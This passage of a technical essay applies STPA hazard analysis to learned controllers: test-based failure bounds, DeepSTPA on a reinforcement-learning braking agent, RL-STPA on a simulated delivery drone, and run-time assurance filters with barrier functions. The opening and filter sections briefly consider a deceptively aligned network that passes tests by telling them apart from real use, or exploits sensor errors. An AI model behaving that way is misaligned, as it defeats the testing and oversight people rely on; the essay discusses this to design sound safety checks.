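the probability that π(s) is in U(s) is at most ε, when s comes from the test conditions D.

Engineers can estimate ε by testing. If n independent trials produce no unsafe action, they can say with 95% confidence that ε is below about 3/n, because a component with that failure rate would pass all n trials only about one time in twenty. Three thousand trials without an unsafe action give a limit of 0.1%. But the limit holds only under D. In mazes where all the doors are red and nothing else is, the robot that seeks red things would pass any number of trials. A deceptively aligned system would also pass if it could tell the test from real use. Demski points out that a very low error rate is little comfort if the one error comes when it does the most damage. He suggests weighting errors by importance,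 which would require the testers to know in advance which moments matter.

The forum proposal needs a bound on the objective. Such a bound would establish that the criterion used by the network's own search belongs to some acceptable set, such as "reach the door" and not "reach something red". Researchers cannot tell which criterion the network uses from its behaviour in situations where the two agree. They would have to find the search, decode its criterion and show that nothing else in the network chooses the outputs, or prove that the training process could not have produced any other criterion. Demski considers one definition based on whether the model contains a compressed representation of goals. He is unsure whether ruling out such representations would rule out every dangerous model.

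Even if a trained network's objective were proven, much of the hazard analysis would remain. A robot whose only objective is to reach the door can still drive into a fuel tank if its process model identifies the tank as a door.

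## An emergency braking system analysed down to the layers of its network

The most direct attempt to apply STPA inside a trained network is DeepSTPA, a method from research on vehicle safety. It grew out of work on HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), an older method from the process industries that prompts analysts with guide words such as "more" and "late". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, adapted HAZOP to systems with learned components. In 2023, three members of that team and new co-authors published DeepSTPA, along with a survey of how others had applied STPA to such systems.

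The survey began with 144 papers and kept 31, most of them about vehicles, ships or robots. Nearly all modelled the system only in operation and left out the development process that produced its learned parts. None modelled the inside of a component, so a neural network appeared as a single box. DeepSTPA extends the control structure with loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It also adds loops between the layers of the network, so that an analyst can trace a hazard to the part of the network where it begins.

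### The braking agent

The researchers tried DeepSTPA on an automatic emergency brake and compared it with a conventional STPA analysis from an earlier paper. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) had applied all four methods to this type of system. The system's sensors detect objects on the road, and its controller warns the driver of a possible collision and brakes partially or fully. An obvious unsafe control action is not giving the brake command while a pedestrian is crossing ahead.

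In the DeepSTPA version, the controller is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent comes from *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Chae, Kang and colleagues trained it in simulation for a single situation. A car drives along a straight road towards a pedestrian, who may step out or stay on the pavement. Every tenth of a second, the agent chooses between not braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared.

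The agent's network is small, with about 23,000 learned parameters. It receives 15 numbers: the car's speed and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's relative position at each of the last five time steps. These pass through five hidden layers of 100, 70, 50, 70 and 100 nodes to produce four outputs, one for each braking option. Each output estimates the total reward from choosing that option, with later rewards counting for less. The software picks the option with the highest estimate.

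### Hazards that begin in development

Two details of how Chae and colleagues trained the agent show why the development loops are worth adding. The first is how they chose training examples. At each step, the training software drew 32 past experiences at random from a store of 10,000. Because collisions were rare, few draws included one, and the agent's behaviour kept fluctuating. The researchers added a second store, called trauma memory, that held only collisions, and drew ten more experiences from it at each step. The agent's total reward then steadied after about 2,000 episodes.

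In a development loop, the training software is a controller and the agent is the process it controls. If the training software does not supply collision experiences while the agent is learning to brake, that is an ordinary unsafe control action. An analyst who diagrammed only the finished car could not record this action, because the diagram would not include the training software.

The second detail is the reward itself. With the constants that Chae and colleagues chose, the reward at each time step was

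r = −(0.001d² + 0.1)b − (0.01v² + 100)c

Here d is the distance ahead to the pedestrian, b is the speed lost in that step, v is the car's speed, and c is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages braking too early. The second penalises collisions more heavily at higher speeds, because the researchers wanted the agent to slow down even when it could not avoid hitting someone.

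The constants do not fully achieve this. Suppose a collision is certain and speeds are in metres per second, as in the simulation. At speed v, slowing by one more metre per second before impact reduces the collision penalty by about 0.02v, but the braking itself incurs a penalty of at least 0.1. The reduction equals that minimum braking penalty at v = 5, or 18 kilometres per hour. Below that speed, an agent that maximised this reward perfectly would have no reason to brake further before hitting the pedestrian. In STPA's terms, the developers gave too little weight to speed in a context where some collisions are unavoidable. The trained network may not behave this way, since it only approximates the reward, but the flaw is visible in the formula before any training.

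### Whether a layer is a controller

DeepSTPA's second extension is more doubtful. One of its unsafe control actions concerns a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image. The braking agent receives no image and has no such layer, since every node in one layer of its network connects to every node in the next. The unsafe control action could apply to a camera system that supplies the pedestrian's position, but not to the network the case is supposed to model.

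Even with the right layers in the diagram, the arrows between them might not represent control actions. Leveson and Thomas warn that one component can influence another without controlling it. For example, a high-temperature signal may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the signal is feedback and has no authority over the controller. They describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, typically while supervising the lower component and intervening when necessary. Their diagrams also allow arrows for information that is neither control nor feedback.

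In the braking agent, hidden layer k computes

hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where hₖ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, Wₖ and bₖ are learned parameters that stay fixed after training, and σ leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. It is tempting to object that a layer cannot be a controller because it merely carries out a calculation. But a thermostat also follows a fixed rule, and STPA treats it as a controller. The important difference is that a designer gave the thermostat a responsibility, to keep the room at a certain temperature, and a sensor that shows whether its commands are working. The third layer of the braking agent has neither.

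The *Handbook* encourages analysts to look inside a controller. In its main example, an aircraft's brake control unit contains an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller, because the unit has two jobs. Leveson and Thomas advise naming controllers after such roles, using "Autobrake Controller" rather than "Single Board Computer". "Layer 3" has the same fault as "Single Board Computer" because it identifies a component without indicating its purpose. The job of detecting a crossing pedestrian might also be spread over several layers or share one layer with other jobs.

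The four types of unsafe control action are also a poor fit. A layer in this network produces its output on every pass, always after the layer before it. It cannot withhold a command, give it out of order or stop it too soon unless something goes wrong with the computer running the network. That leaves only the type in which giving the command is hazardous, and here the analyst has to determine which outputs are dangerous. With s again the true state and U(s) the commands that are unsafe in it, let Tₖ be everything the agent computes after layer k. The unsafe outputs of layer k are then

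Uₖ(s) = {h : Tₖ(h) is in U(s)}

An output of layer k is unsafe if the later layers would turn it into an unsafe brake command. The requirement on layer k is therefore the requirement on the brake, restated for an earlier point in the network. The requirement on layer k also changes whenever retraining alters the later layers, even if layer k stays the same.

Looking at layers can still help engineers find causes. All the information that reaches the brake must pass through the middle layer's 50 numbers. If a crossing pedestrian and a standing one produced the same 50 numbers, no later layer could distinguish them, and engineers would know the fault lay in the first half of the network. DeepSTPA's stated purpose is to detect root causes like this.

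Leveson and Thomas offer the further defence that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results, because a problem the analyst misses among the commands will turn up among the feedback. By that standard, a diagram that shows layers as controllers can serve as a list of places to look for faults. But it could not support the forum proposal, which depended on some parts of a network having real authority over others.

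### Feedback between layers

A control loop also needs a return path. While the braking agent is running, no later layer passes anything back to an earlier one. The only loop runs through the whole network, the car and the road. The car slows, the sensors take new readings, and a tenth of a second later those readings enter the first layer.

During training, information does travel backwards. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. The training algorithm uses this information to change the parameters, but the earlier layers don't use it to choose their next output. In STPA's terms, the algorithm is therefore the controller and the parameters are the process. This loop belongs with DeepSTPA's first extension and stops when training ends.

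### Whether a search would show up

Suppose the braking agent had learned to plan. Its early layers might estimate how fast the pedestrian is walking, its middle layers might project the car's position under different amounts of braking, and its last layers might compare the results. A diagram of the layers would show this as six arrows carrying numbers forward. The diagram would have the same six arrows if the network had learned a set of stock responses and did no planning, or if it had not been trained and its parameters were still random.

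The diagram depends on the number and order of the layers, which the designers chose. Even a carefully drawn diagram cannot reveal an internal optimiser, because whether the network contains one depends on the parameters learned in training. Researchers found plans in Sokoban networks by studying the networks' activity.

The braking agent has one visible search, the final step that compares four estimates. Programmers wrote that step, so the search is not learned, although the estimates are. Engineers could test the estimates, for instance by checking that the estimated value of not braking falls when a pedestrian steps into the road. That test would not show whether the earlier layers also perform a search.

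### What the braking case bounds

The DeepSTPA analysis identifies hazards and possible causes, but does not bound the agent's actions, behaviour or objective. The nearest thing to a bound comes from simulations that Chae and colleagues ran six years earlier. They tested the agent on crossing pedestrians, with 10,000 trials for each of several warning times. The warning time is how long the car, at the speed it is travelling when the pedestrian steps out, would take to reach the pedestrian's position. There were no collisions at warning times above 1.5 seconds. For each of those warning times, that supports a bound on the agent's behaviour, a collision rate of at most about 3/10,000 (0.03%) with 95% confidence.

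The tests covered only a straight road with one pedestrian walking at 2 to 4 metres per second, and the simulator supplied the pedestrian's position with only slight errors. The bound would not cover a camera that failed to notice the pedestrian, although this is one of the first scenarios an STPA analyst would write down.

Some collisions did occur with shorter warnings. Chae and colleagues report that the agent braked fully in these cases but the car had been going too fast. At 60 kilometres per hour, the highest starting speed in the simulation, full braking takes about 14 metres. The researchers also counted passing within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian as a collision, so the car needs about 17 metres, which it covers in just over one second. With less warning than that, every available brake command is unsafe. Neither a better network nor a filter on its outputs would help, so another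 controller would have to enforce the safety constraint, such as one that limits the car's speed where pedestrians are close to the road.

### Later work

Few researchers have followed DeepSTPA in analysing a network's individual layers. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *UniSTPA*, which analyses a system for automated motorway driving. They describe the analysis as reaching the model's internal layers, but the smallest units in their diagram are modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. They deliberately chose a design in which such modules have explicit interfaces, even though a single training process adjusts them all. The designers had thus already given the modules the boundaries and roles that the braking agent's layers lack.

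The development loops have had more influence. Kou and colleagues give 14 examples of unsafe control actions, only three of which occur while the car is on the road. The others occur earlier, such as when the training scenes lack complex weaving traffic at motorway junctions or a map omits temporary speed limits. In one, training prioritises efficient cruising over safe merging, which is a fault in the developers' own objective.

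The entries become less precise once the analysis moves inside the model. Kou and colleagues list an inaccurate prediction that another vehicle will change lanes as an unsafe control action, and classify it as a timing error. Leveson and Thomas would list it as a cause of an unsafe command, because a wrong prediction is a false belief about the road. The proposed causes are still useful. They include delays between modules, too few examples of lane changes, and a training measure that gives lane changes too little weight. Kou and colleagues also design monitors that can shut the system down or prompt the driver to take over, but they leave mathematical assurances about the network to future work.

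Studies of other AI systems have mostly treated the model as a single component and extended the diagram to include more of what surrounds it. In the analysis by Mylius, the controllers are people, teams, programs and agents built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also considers human oversight and government regulation, and one of its unsafe control actions is an output check that suppresses correct answers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to both the development and the operation of AI systems, from linear regression to generative models. The main example in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is a hazard in which the safeguards around a deployed model do not match what the model can do.

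Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) disagree most clearly with the layer-level approach. In *RL-STPA*, they also analyse an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but they argue that its control logic is spread across its network, which makes it hard to isolate the decision behind any particular action. They therefore treat the network as a black box and divide the agent's mission into phases, examining how it behaves in each.

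## A drone trained by reinforcement learning and tested in wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrate RL-STPA, their black-box method, on a simulated delivery drone modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. The drone takes off from a pad, crosses open air, flies through a forest and delivers a package. It navigates using a laser distance sensor, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It must stay below 15 metres per second (m/s), keep at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle and deliver the package within half a metre of the target.

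### Why ordinary STPA stalls

In a conventional drone, a planning module might send the motor controller a command to pass a tree on the left. An STPA analyst can ask when giving or withholding that command would be dangerous. The trained agent has no such command to list, because its network turns sensor readings directly into control outputs. The decision to go left exists only as a pattern across many learned parameters and successive outputs.

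The analyst could examine the network's outputs instead, since the network as a whole is still a controller. But whether an output is safe depends on the drone's position, speed and tilt, the wind, and what the network will do over the next second or two. The train door had four commands and a handful of contexts, whereas the drone's outputs and contexts vary continuously. Senczyszyn and colleagues judge that analysing all the combinations at once would quickly become intractable.

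### Phases instead of commands

The method begins like any STPA, by identifying losses and hazards. The hazards are that the drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The team divides the mission into three phases: take-off and flight between points, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the agent on the whole mission, so it can learn strategies that span the phases, but test it on each phase separately.

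This makes the analysis manageable, but it assumes that a phase goes the same way in isolation as in the mission. The obstacle test starts the drone at a fixed distance from a tree. On a real delivery, the drone's speed and tilt as it reached the tree would depend on the previous phase, and some of those states may never occur in the test.

For obstacle avoidance, the team writes one UCA of each type:

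- The agent does not avoid an obstacle that it is approaching.
- It takes avoiding action when no obstacle is there, which could lead to a manoeuvre it cannot recover from.
- It starts avoiding the obstacle too late.
- It avoids the obstacle with too little force to keep a safe distance.

These entries are less precise than the ones for the train door. "Obstacle avoidance" describes a result rather than a command that the network issues, and an observer can tell whether the agent achieved it only by looking at the flight path. Three of the four entries therefore come close to restating the hazard, that the drone gets too near a tree. An entry such as "the agent accelerates towards a tree less than a metre away" would give engineers a condition they could check in the flight logs.

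To find loss scenarios, Senczyszyn and colleagues disturb the agent and watch what goes wrong. They add noise, blind spots and delay to the sensors, lag and noise to the motors, and wind, fog and moving obstacles. A loss scenario in RL-STPA is closer to a set of conditions under which the drone fails than to an explanation of the failure. The researchers acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have little insight into why the network made its decisions.

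A full grid over those eight disturbances, with five levels of each, would have 5⁸ = 390,625 conditions, or nearly eight million flights at 20 per condition. The published experiments vary only the wind and the number of trees, one at a time. But *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on drone landing, reports that failure rates rose by up to 60% under combined disturbances.

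### The test flights

The team trained the agent for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the obstacle test, the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a target on the other. The simulated drone made 20 flights in each condition. The last column of the table, calculated from these results, gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

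| Condition | Successful flights | Success rate | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 of 20 | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 95% | 22% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 55% | 65% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 40% | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 of 20 | 90% | 28% |

The fall from 95% to 55% is too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 55% to 40% could be. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials for each rate.

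Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 m/s mainly to control actions that were too weak or too strong, but this doesn't explain why the flights failed. The agent may never have learned to correct for wind because its training included too little of it, or the aircraft may lack the power to do so.

*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) offers a way to separate these causes by flying different controllers on the same aircraft. In simulated turbulence at 8 m/s, agents trained with PPO crashed a 27-gram Crazyflie in 36% to 58% of flights, while a conventional controller crashed it in at most 10%. At 12 m/s every controller failed, because the wind was faster than the drone could physically fly. Better training could therefore help at 8 m/s but not at 12 m/s.

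Yet the drone in the RL-STPA tests got past the tree in 8 of 20 flights at 18 m/s. The tasks differ, since Huang's drones were hovering, but a gap this wide suggests that the two simulators also model wind differently. A wind limit taken from either one depends partly on the simulator.

### A hazard behind the perfect score

In calm air with a single tree, the agent succeeded in all 20 flights but came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues write that this violation did not lead to a loss scenario, though there was no gust to push the drone into the tree. By STPA's definition the violation is already a hazard, and it is the first on the team's own list. Leveson and Thomas use aircraft that violate minimum separation as a standard example of a hazard, and explain that a hazard does not always lead to a loss.

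The paper does not report how many of the 20 flights came too close. If only one did, the upper limit on the rate of this hazard would be 22%. If all did, the tests would set no upper limit. In the earlier slides *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) describe the minimum separation in calm air as "maintained", which contradicts the paper.

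Success at the task can be a poor guide to safety. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated car, also trained with PPO, that completed its task in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded its safety limit in 19.5% of them. The paper counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds the safety limit. By that rule, the drone's score in calm air would be below 100%.

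Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This conclusion disregards their own safety constraint, because the agent broke the 0.25-metre margin. One could argue that the margin is cautious and that the drone hit nothing, but then the team should lower the requirement and justify the new figure.

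The wind limit also needs a controller to enforce it. None of the drone's sensors measures wind directly, so an operator would have to decide when to launch and would need to know about gusts inside the forest.

### What 20 flights can support

Suppose a drone makes n independent flights and fails k of them. The upper limit p is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

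Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k

With no failures in 20 flights, this reduces to (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The 3/n rule gives 15%, because it is an approximation that works better for larger samples. With one failure, the equation becomes

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05

and p is 21.6%. The wind speed that the team declared acceptable therefore leaves room for a drone that fails more than one flight in five. The true rate could also be below 1%, since 20 flights cannot separate the two. Even a perfect score is weak evidence: a drone that fails one flight in ten will get through 20 flights without a failure about one time in eight.

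How the team chose 4.5 m/s weakens the limit further. They tested five wind speeds and picked the highest at which the agent did well, so a lucky run could have influenced the choice. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) analyses a similar problem, in which engineers test several control policies and choose the one with the best bound. That policy may have come out best by luck, so its bound can be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. The paper's remedy is to calculate each bound at a higher confidence level. For five wind speeds, that means using about 99% instead of 95%, which raises the limit at 4.5 m/s from 22% to 29%.

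In a simulator, the obvious solution is to run more flights. According to GS and colleagues, 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 with one, are enough to put the failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Real flights cost more, so samples of 20 are easier to excuse. In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone among indoor obstacles in wind from fans, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That result does not depend on a simulator's model of wind, but the failure rate could still be as high as 28%.

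Engineers would also learn little about other trees from more flights past the same tree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes this point about robot hands, arguing that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot tried, not how many attempts it made. The RL-STPA results cover two arrangements of trees, a small sample of those a drone could meet in a forest.

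### Feeding the failures back into training

The last part of the method uses the failures to improve the agent. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level, and changed the reward to penalise the agent for coming too close to obstacles. The paper omits the results for lack of space. According to the 2025 slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If 95% again means 19 flights out of 20, the upper limit on the failure rate is the same 22%.

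Retraining changes the network, so the earlier results, including those in calm air, no longer apply. Once the agent has practised at 9 m/s, its success at 9 m/s is also weaker evidence of how it copes with conditions it has never met. The new penalty reduces the reward for close passes but does not rule them out. If cutting past a tree at 0.2 metres gains more reward than the penalty takes away, an agent that maximises the reward will do it.

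### Outside the tested conditions

The limits in the table are bounds on behaviour, and they apply to flights drawn from the same conditions as the tests. According to Vincent and colleagues, such bounds assume that the simulator matches reality exactly and that the runs are independent. They also show that if the first assumption fails and the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the upper limit rises by α. An α of ten percentage points would raise the 22% limit to 32%. The simulated flights contain no information about α, so engineers have to justify a value from what they know about the real drone and wind.

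An agent's failure rate can rise sharply when conditions change. The car that completed its task in 10,000 episodes had an upper limit of about 0.04% on its task failure rate. When GS and colleagues added random noise to its sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each reading's range, it failed the task in 70% of episodes. Twice as much noise in its actions caused no task failures. Agents can also cope well outside their training conditions. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) describes a simulated drone that trained in winds of 3 to 12 m/s and stayed under control in all 90 test flights at 13 to 15 m/s. In each case, the researchers had to test the agent under the new conditions to learn how it would perform.

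More trials under the original conditions would not have helped. Two networks could choose the same action in every situation the tests can produce, yet one could fly safely everywhere while the other dives whenever it sees an orange trail marker, which the simulated forest does not contain. Any set of test results is equally probable for both networks, whether it comes from 20 flights or 20 million, so both receive the same bound. Adding markers to the simulation would help only if they appeared often enough. If one flight in a hundred had a marker, 20 flights would include no markers about 82% of the time.

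Testers can improve their chances of finding a failure by searching for one instead of sampling conditions at random. *Physical AI* describes methods that adjust the disturbances in a simulator until the robot fails, and Senczyszyn and colleagues plan to replace their grid with a search that concentrates on high-risk regions. Such searches can find rare failures with fewer flights, but only those caused by disturbances the simulator can represent.

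Senczyszyn and colleagues state that RL-STPA "cannot provide formal guarantees for arbitrary neural policies" and that its tests may miss rare cases. They suggest combining it with formal verification, because a proof can cover situations that no test flight has reached.

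## A neural network controller behind a safety filter

Existing formal verification methods scale poorly to neural networks, as Senczyszyn and colleagues point out. Run-time assurance avoids this problem. Engineers put a small program between the network and the machine it controls that checks each command and replaces any that would lead to danger. They then need a proof only for the small program, and the network can remain a black box.

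Testing alone could not realistically demonstrate the level of safety that aviation expects. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, cites commercial aviation's threshold of one in a billion flight hours for an "extremely improbable" failure. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

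*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to apply STPA to a neural network behind such a filter. It covers a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. A filter would stop the wingman from colliding with the lead or leaving the test range.

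### How run-time assurance works

The filter repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, here the network, reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates where that command would take the machine next.
3. If the machine would still have a way to stay safe from there, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter sends a different command.

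The last step has two main designs. In the older one, called the Simplex architecture, the filter switches to a backup controller that performs a prepared manoeuvre. In the newer one, the filter interferes as little as possible by looking for the safe command closest to the one the network proposed. Have Leash would use the newer design.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. The American F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which predicts where the aircraft would go if it rolled level and pulled up. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, it performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

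This arrangement lets developers retrain the network without redoing the safety proof. Someone still has to verify the filter, and a second filter added to check the first would also need verifying, so designers usually keep the filter simple enough to prove correct. *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control System* takes this approach for a small satellite, combining formal proof with a Simplex filter that switches from an unverified controller to a verified one.

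### The safe set

A car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour, has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that satisfy the safety constraint now from states from which the machine can keep satisfying it. The filter has to keep the machine in the second, smaller set.

That set must be invariant. A set of states is invariant under a control rule if a machine that starts in the set and follows the rule never leaves it. An invariant safe set also contains no state in which the constraint is already broken.

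For example, suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a wall at distance d. Its speed is v and its maximum braking is a. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is safe if

d ≥ v²/2a

With a = 5 m/s² and d = 40 m, the speed limit is √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s.

The states that satisfy this condition form an invariant set under full braking. Slowing from v to a lower speed w uses (v² − w²)/2a of the vehicle's available distance. If the vehicle started with at least v²/2a, it has at least w²/2a left, which is the distance it needs to stop from w.

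Braking also takes time to begin. With a reaction delay of t seconds, the vehicle travels a further vt before it starts to slow, so the condition becomes

d ≥ vt + v²/2a

For a delay of 0.5 s, the limit at 40 metres falls from 20 m/s to about 17.7 m/s.

### The barrier function

A filter that waited until the vehicle reached its limit would always intervene with full braking. A control barrier function allows it to act more gradually. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. In every state in the set, some available command must also satisfy

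dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In other words, the safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and it can never become negative.

For the vehicle, the natural choice ignoring the delay is h = d − v²/2a, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Let u be the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Then dh/dt = −v − uv/a. With α(h) = h/2, the condition becomes

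u ≤ −a + ah/2v

Suppose the vehicle is 40 metres from the wall and the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The filter's response depends on the speed.

| Speed | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | Accelerate at 2 m/s², as proposed |
| 16 m/s | 14.4 m | −2.75 m/s² | Brake at 2.75 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

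Full braking keeps h constant, which always satisfies the condition, so the filter can find a permissible command anywhere in the safe set. α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 2h, the vehicle at 16 m/s could still accelerate at up to 4 m/s², but it would have to brake harder later.

An aircraft has several commands and several constraints, so the filter finds the command u closest to the network's proposal that satisfies every barrier condition. Minimising ‖u − u_network‖² subject to these conditions is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly.

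Finding the safe set is harder. Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial that the usual methods scale badly to complex machines and often produce a much smaller set than necessary. An alternative is to simulate a backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air. Another neural network can propose the backup manoeuvre, because the monitor checks each proposal and the machine can always follow the last one that passed.

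### The network's aims do not enter the proof

A short proof shows that a switching filter keeps the machine in a safe set S if it starts there. The filter passes the network's command only after checking that the next state is in S. Otherwise it uses a backup controller B, which keeps the machine in S from any state in S. If the machine is in S now, it is therefore in S at the next step either way, and the same argument applies at every later step.

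The argument does not depend on the network's training, layers or objective, so its bound on actions holds for every possible network. Even if the network contained an internal optimiser that scored plans by how hard the vehicle would hit the wall, the vehicle would still stop short.

An assumption about the network can still slip in unnoticed. The limit of 17.7 m/s assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed during the half-second delay, but the network could be accelerating at the time. If the vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s², the condition for every possible network is

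d ≥ vt + 1.5t² + (v + 3t)²/2a

and the limit drops to about 16.2 m/s.

The designer also has to allow for the largest possible measurement error, not the average one. A sensor that is accurate on most roads may be enough for an ordinary controller, but an optimiser aiming for the wall might seek out the conditions in which the sensor is wrong. The tutorial describes robust barrier functions, whose condition must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. For example, if the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², the limit without a delay is 17.9 m/s instead of 20.

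The bound also covers only the wall, so the same network could drive into a ditch beside the road unless the designers had excluded the ditch from the safe set.

### What STPA found in the formation flight

Hazard analysis determines what belongs in the safe set. In the formation-flight study, Hobbs and colleagues began with five losses: injury or death, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. They derived six hazards, each with a matching constraint. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its permitted airspace, manoeuvre too violently, lose the test data, or fail to carry out the planned operations. The filter mainly enforces two of the six constraints, those on separation and airspace.

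In the control structure, the ground station is at the top, the lead aircraft below it and the wingman at the bottom. Inside the wingman, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the filter. The filter's output passes through a switch to the aircraft's controls. A separate monitor tracks quantities such as speed and the angle of the wings to the airflow. If one of them exceeds its limit, or if the safety pilot on board asks for control, the monitor uses the switch to give the pilot control.

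The analysis lists about 69 unsafe control actions and 86 requirements. The table groups the actions by the link where they occur.

| Link | Given | Not given | Wrong timing | Wrong duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Filter to switch | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Other links in the wingman | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Lead to wingman | 18 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 42 |
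| Total | 27 | 28 | 12 | 2 | 69 |

Most of the 42 entries in the largest group concern the lead's position report. They describe, item by item, what would happen if the report's contents were wrong or missing. Leveson and Thomas would class these reports as feedback, but Hobbs and colleagues deliberately count unsafe feedback as well as unsafe commands. The resulting list is repetitive, which makes omissions easy to spot. For instance, it has an entry for wrong data on how fast the lead is turning about its axes, but none for that data being missing.

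The network accounts for only four entries, and one of them covers every dangerous command it could give. DeepSTPA looked for the origins of such commands in the network's layers. The filter makes that search less urgent here, as the interlock did for the radiation machine, but the entry for the network's dangerous commands stays on the list.

#### Constraints the filter does not enforce

Some of the risks depend on how long they last. Hobbs and colleagues address these with four "soft" safety constraints, which they would use to train the network but not build into the filter. When the wingman is close to the lead, it should stay behind the lead's tail, fly no higher than the lead so that the safety pilot can see it, and approach slowly. It should also avoid the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind the engines.

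Briefly crossing jet wash may be harmless, but lingering in it can make the wingman lose control. The filter has no information about jet wash, so it could steer the wingman into it while correctly avoiding a collision, and the aircraft could crash even if the barrier mathematics contained no errors. The analysis records steering into jet wash as an unsafe control action by the filter and makes the safety pilot responsible for watching for it.

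#### Changes to the design

The boundaries of the test range can change during a flight, so the crew must be able to enter new ones while airborne. If someone enters a boundary so close that the aircraft has no room to turn, the aircraft is outside the safe set from the start and the proof doesn't apply. The analysis led the team to add a check that the wingman is far enough from both the boundary and the lead when a test begins. They debated whether the filter should do this, and decided that the crew's interface should reject a bad boundary before it reaches the filter. They also wrote down a previously unstated assumption that the crew would change the boundary only while the pilot was flying.

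A related requirement covers someone turning the filter off and on again during the flight. The interface must warn the crew if the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the boundary.

The analysis also showed that the wingman needed six more internal signals. Some let the crew adjust the filter and the network, others show them the network's status and which controller is in charge, and the rest record data. Several numbers were still undecided, including how often the filter must run and the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed dangers. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage work.

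### When the proof's assumptions fail

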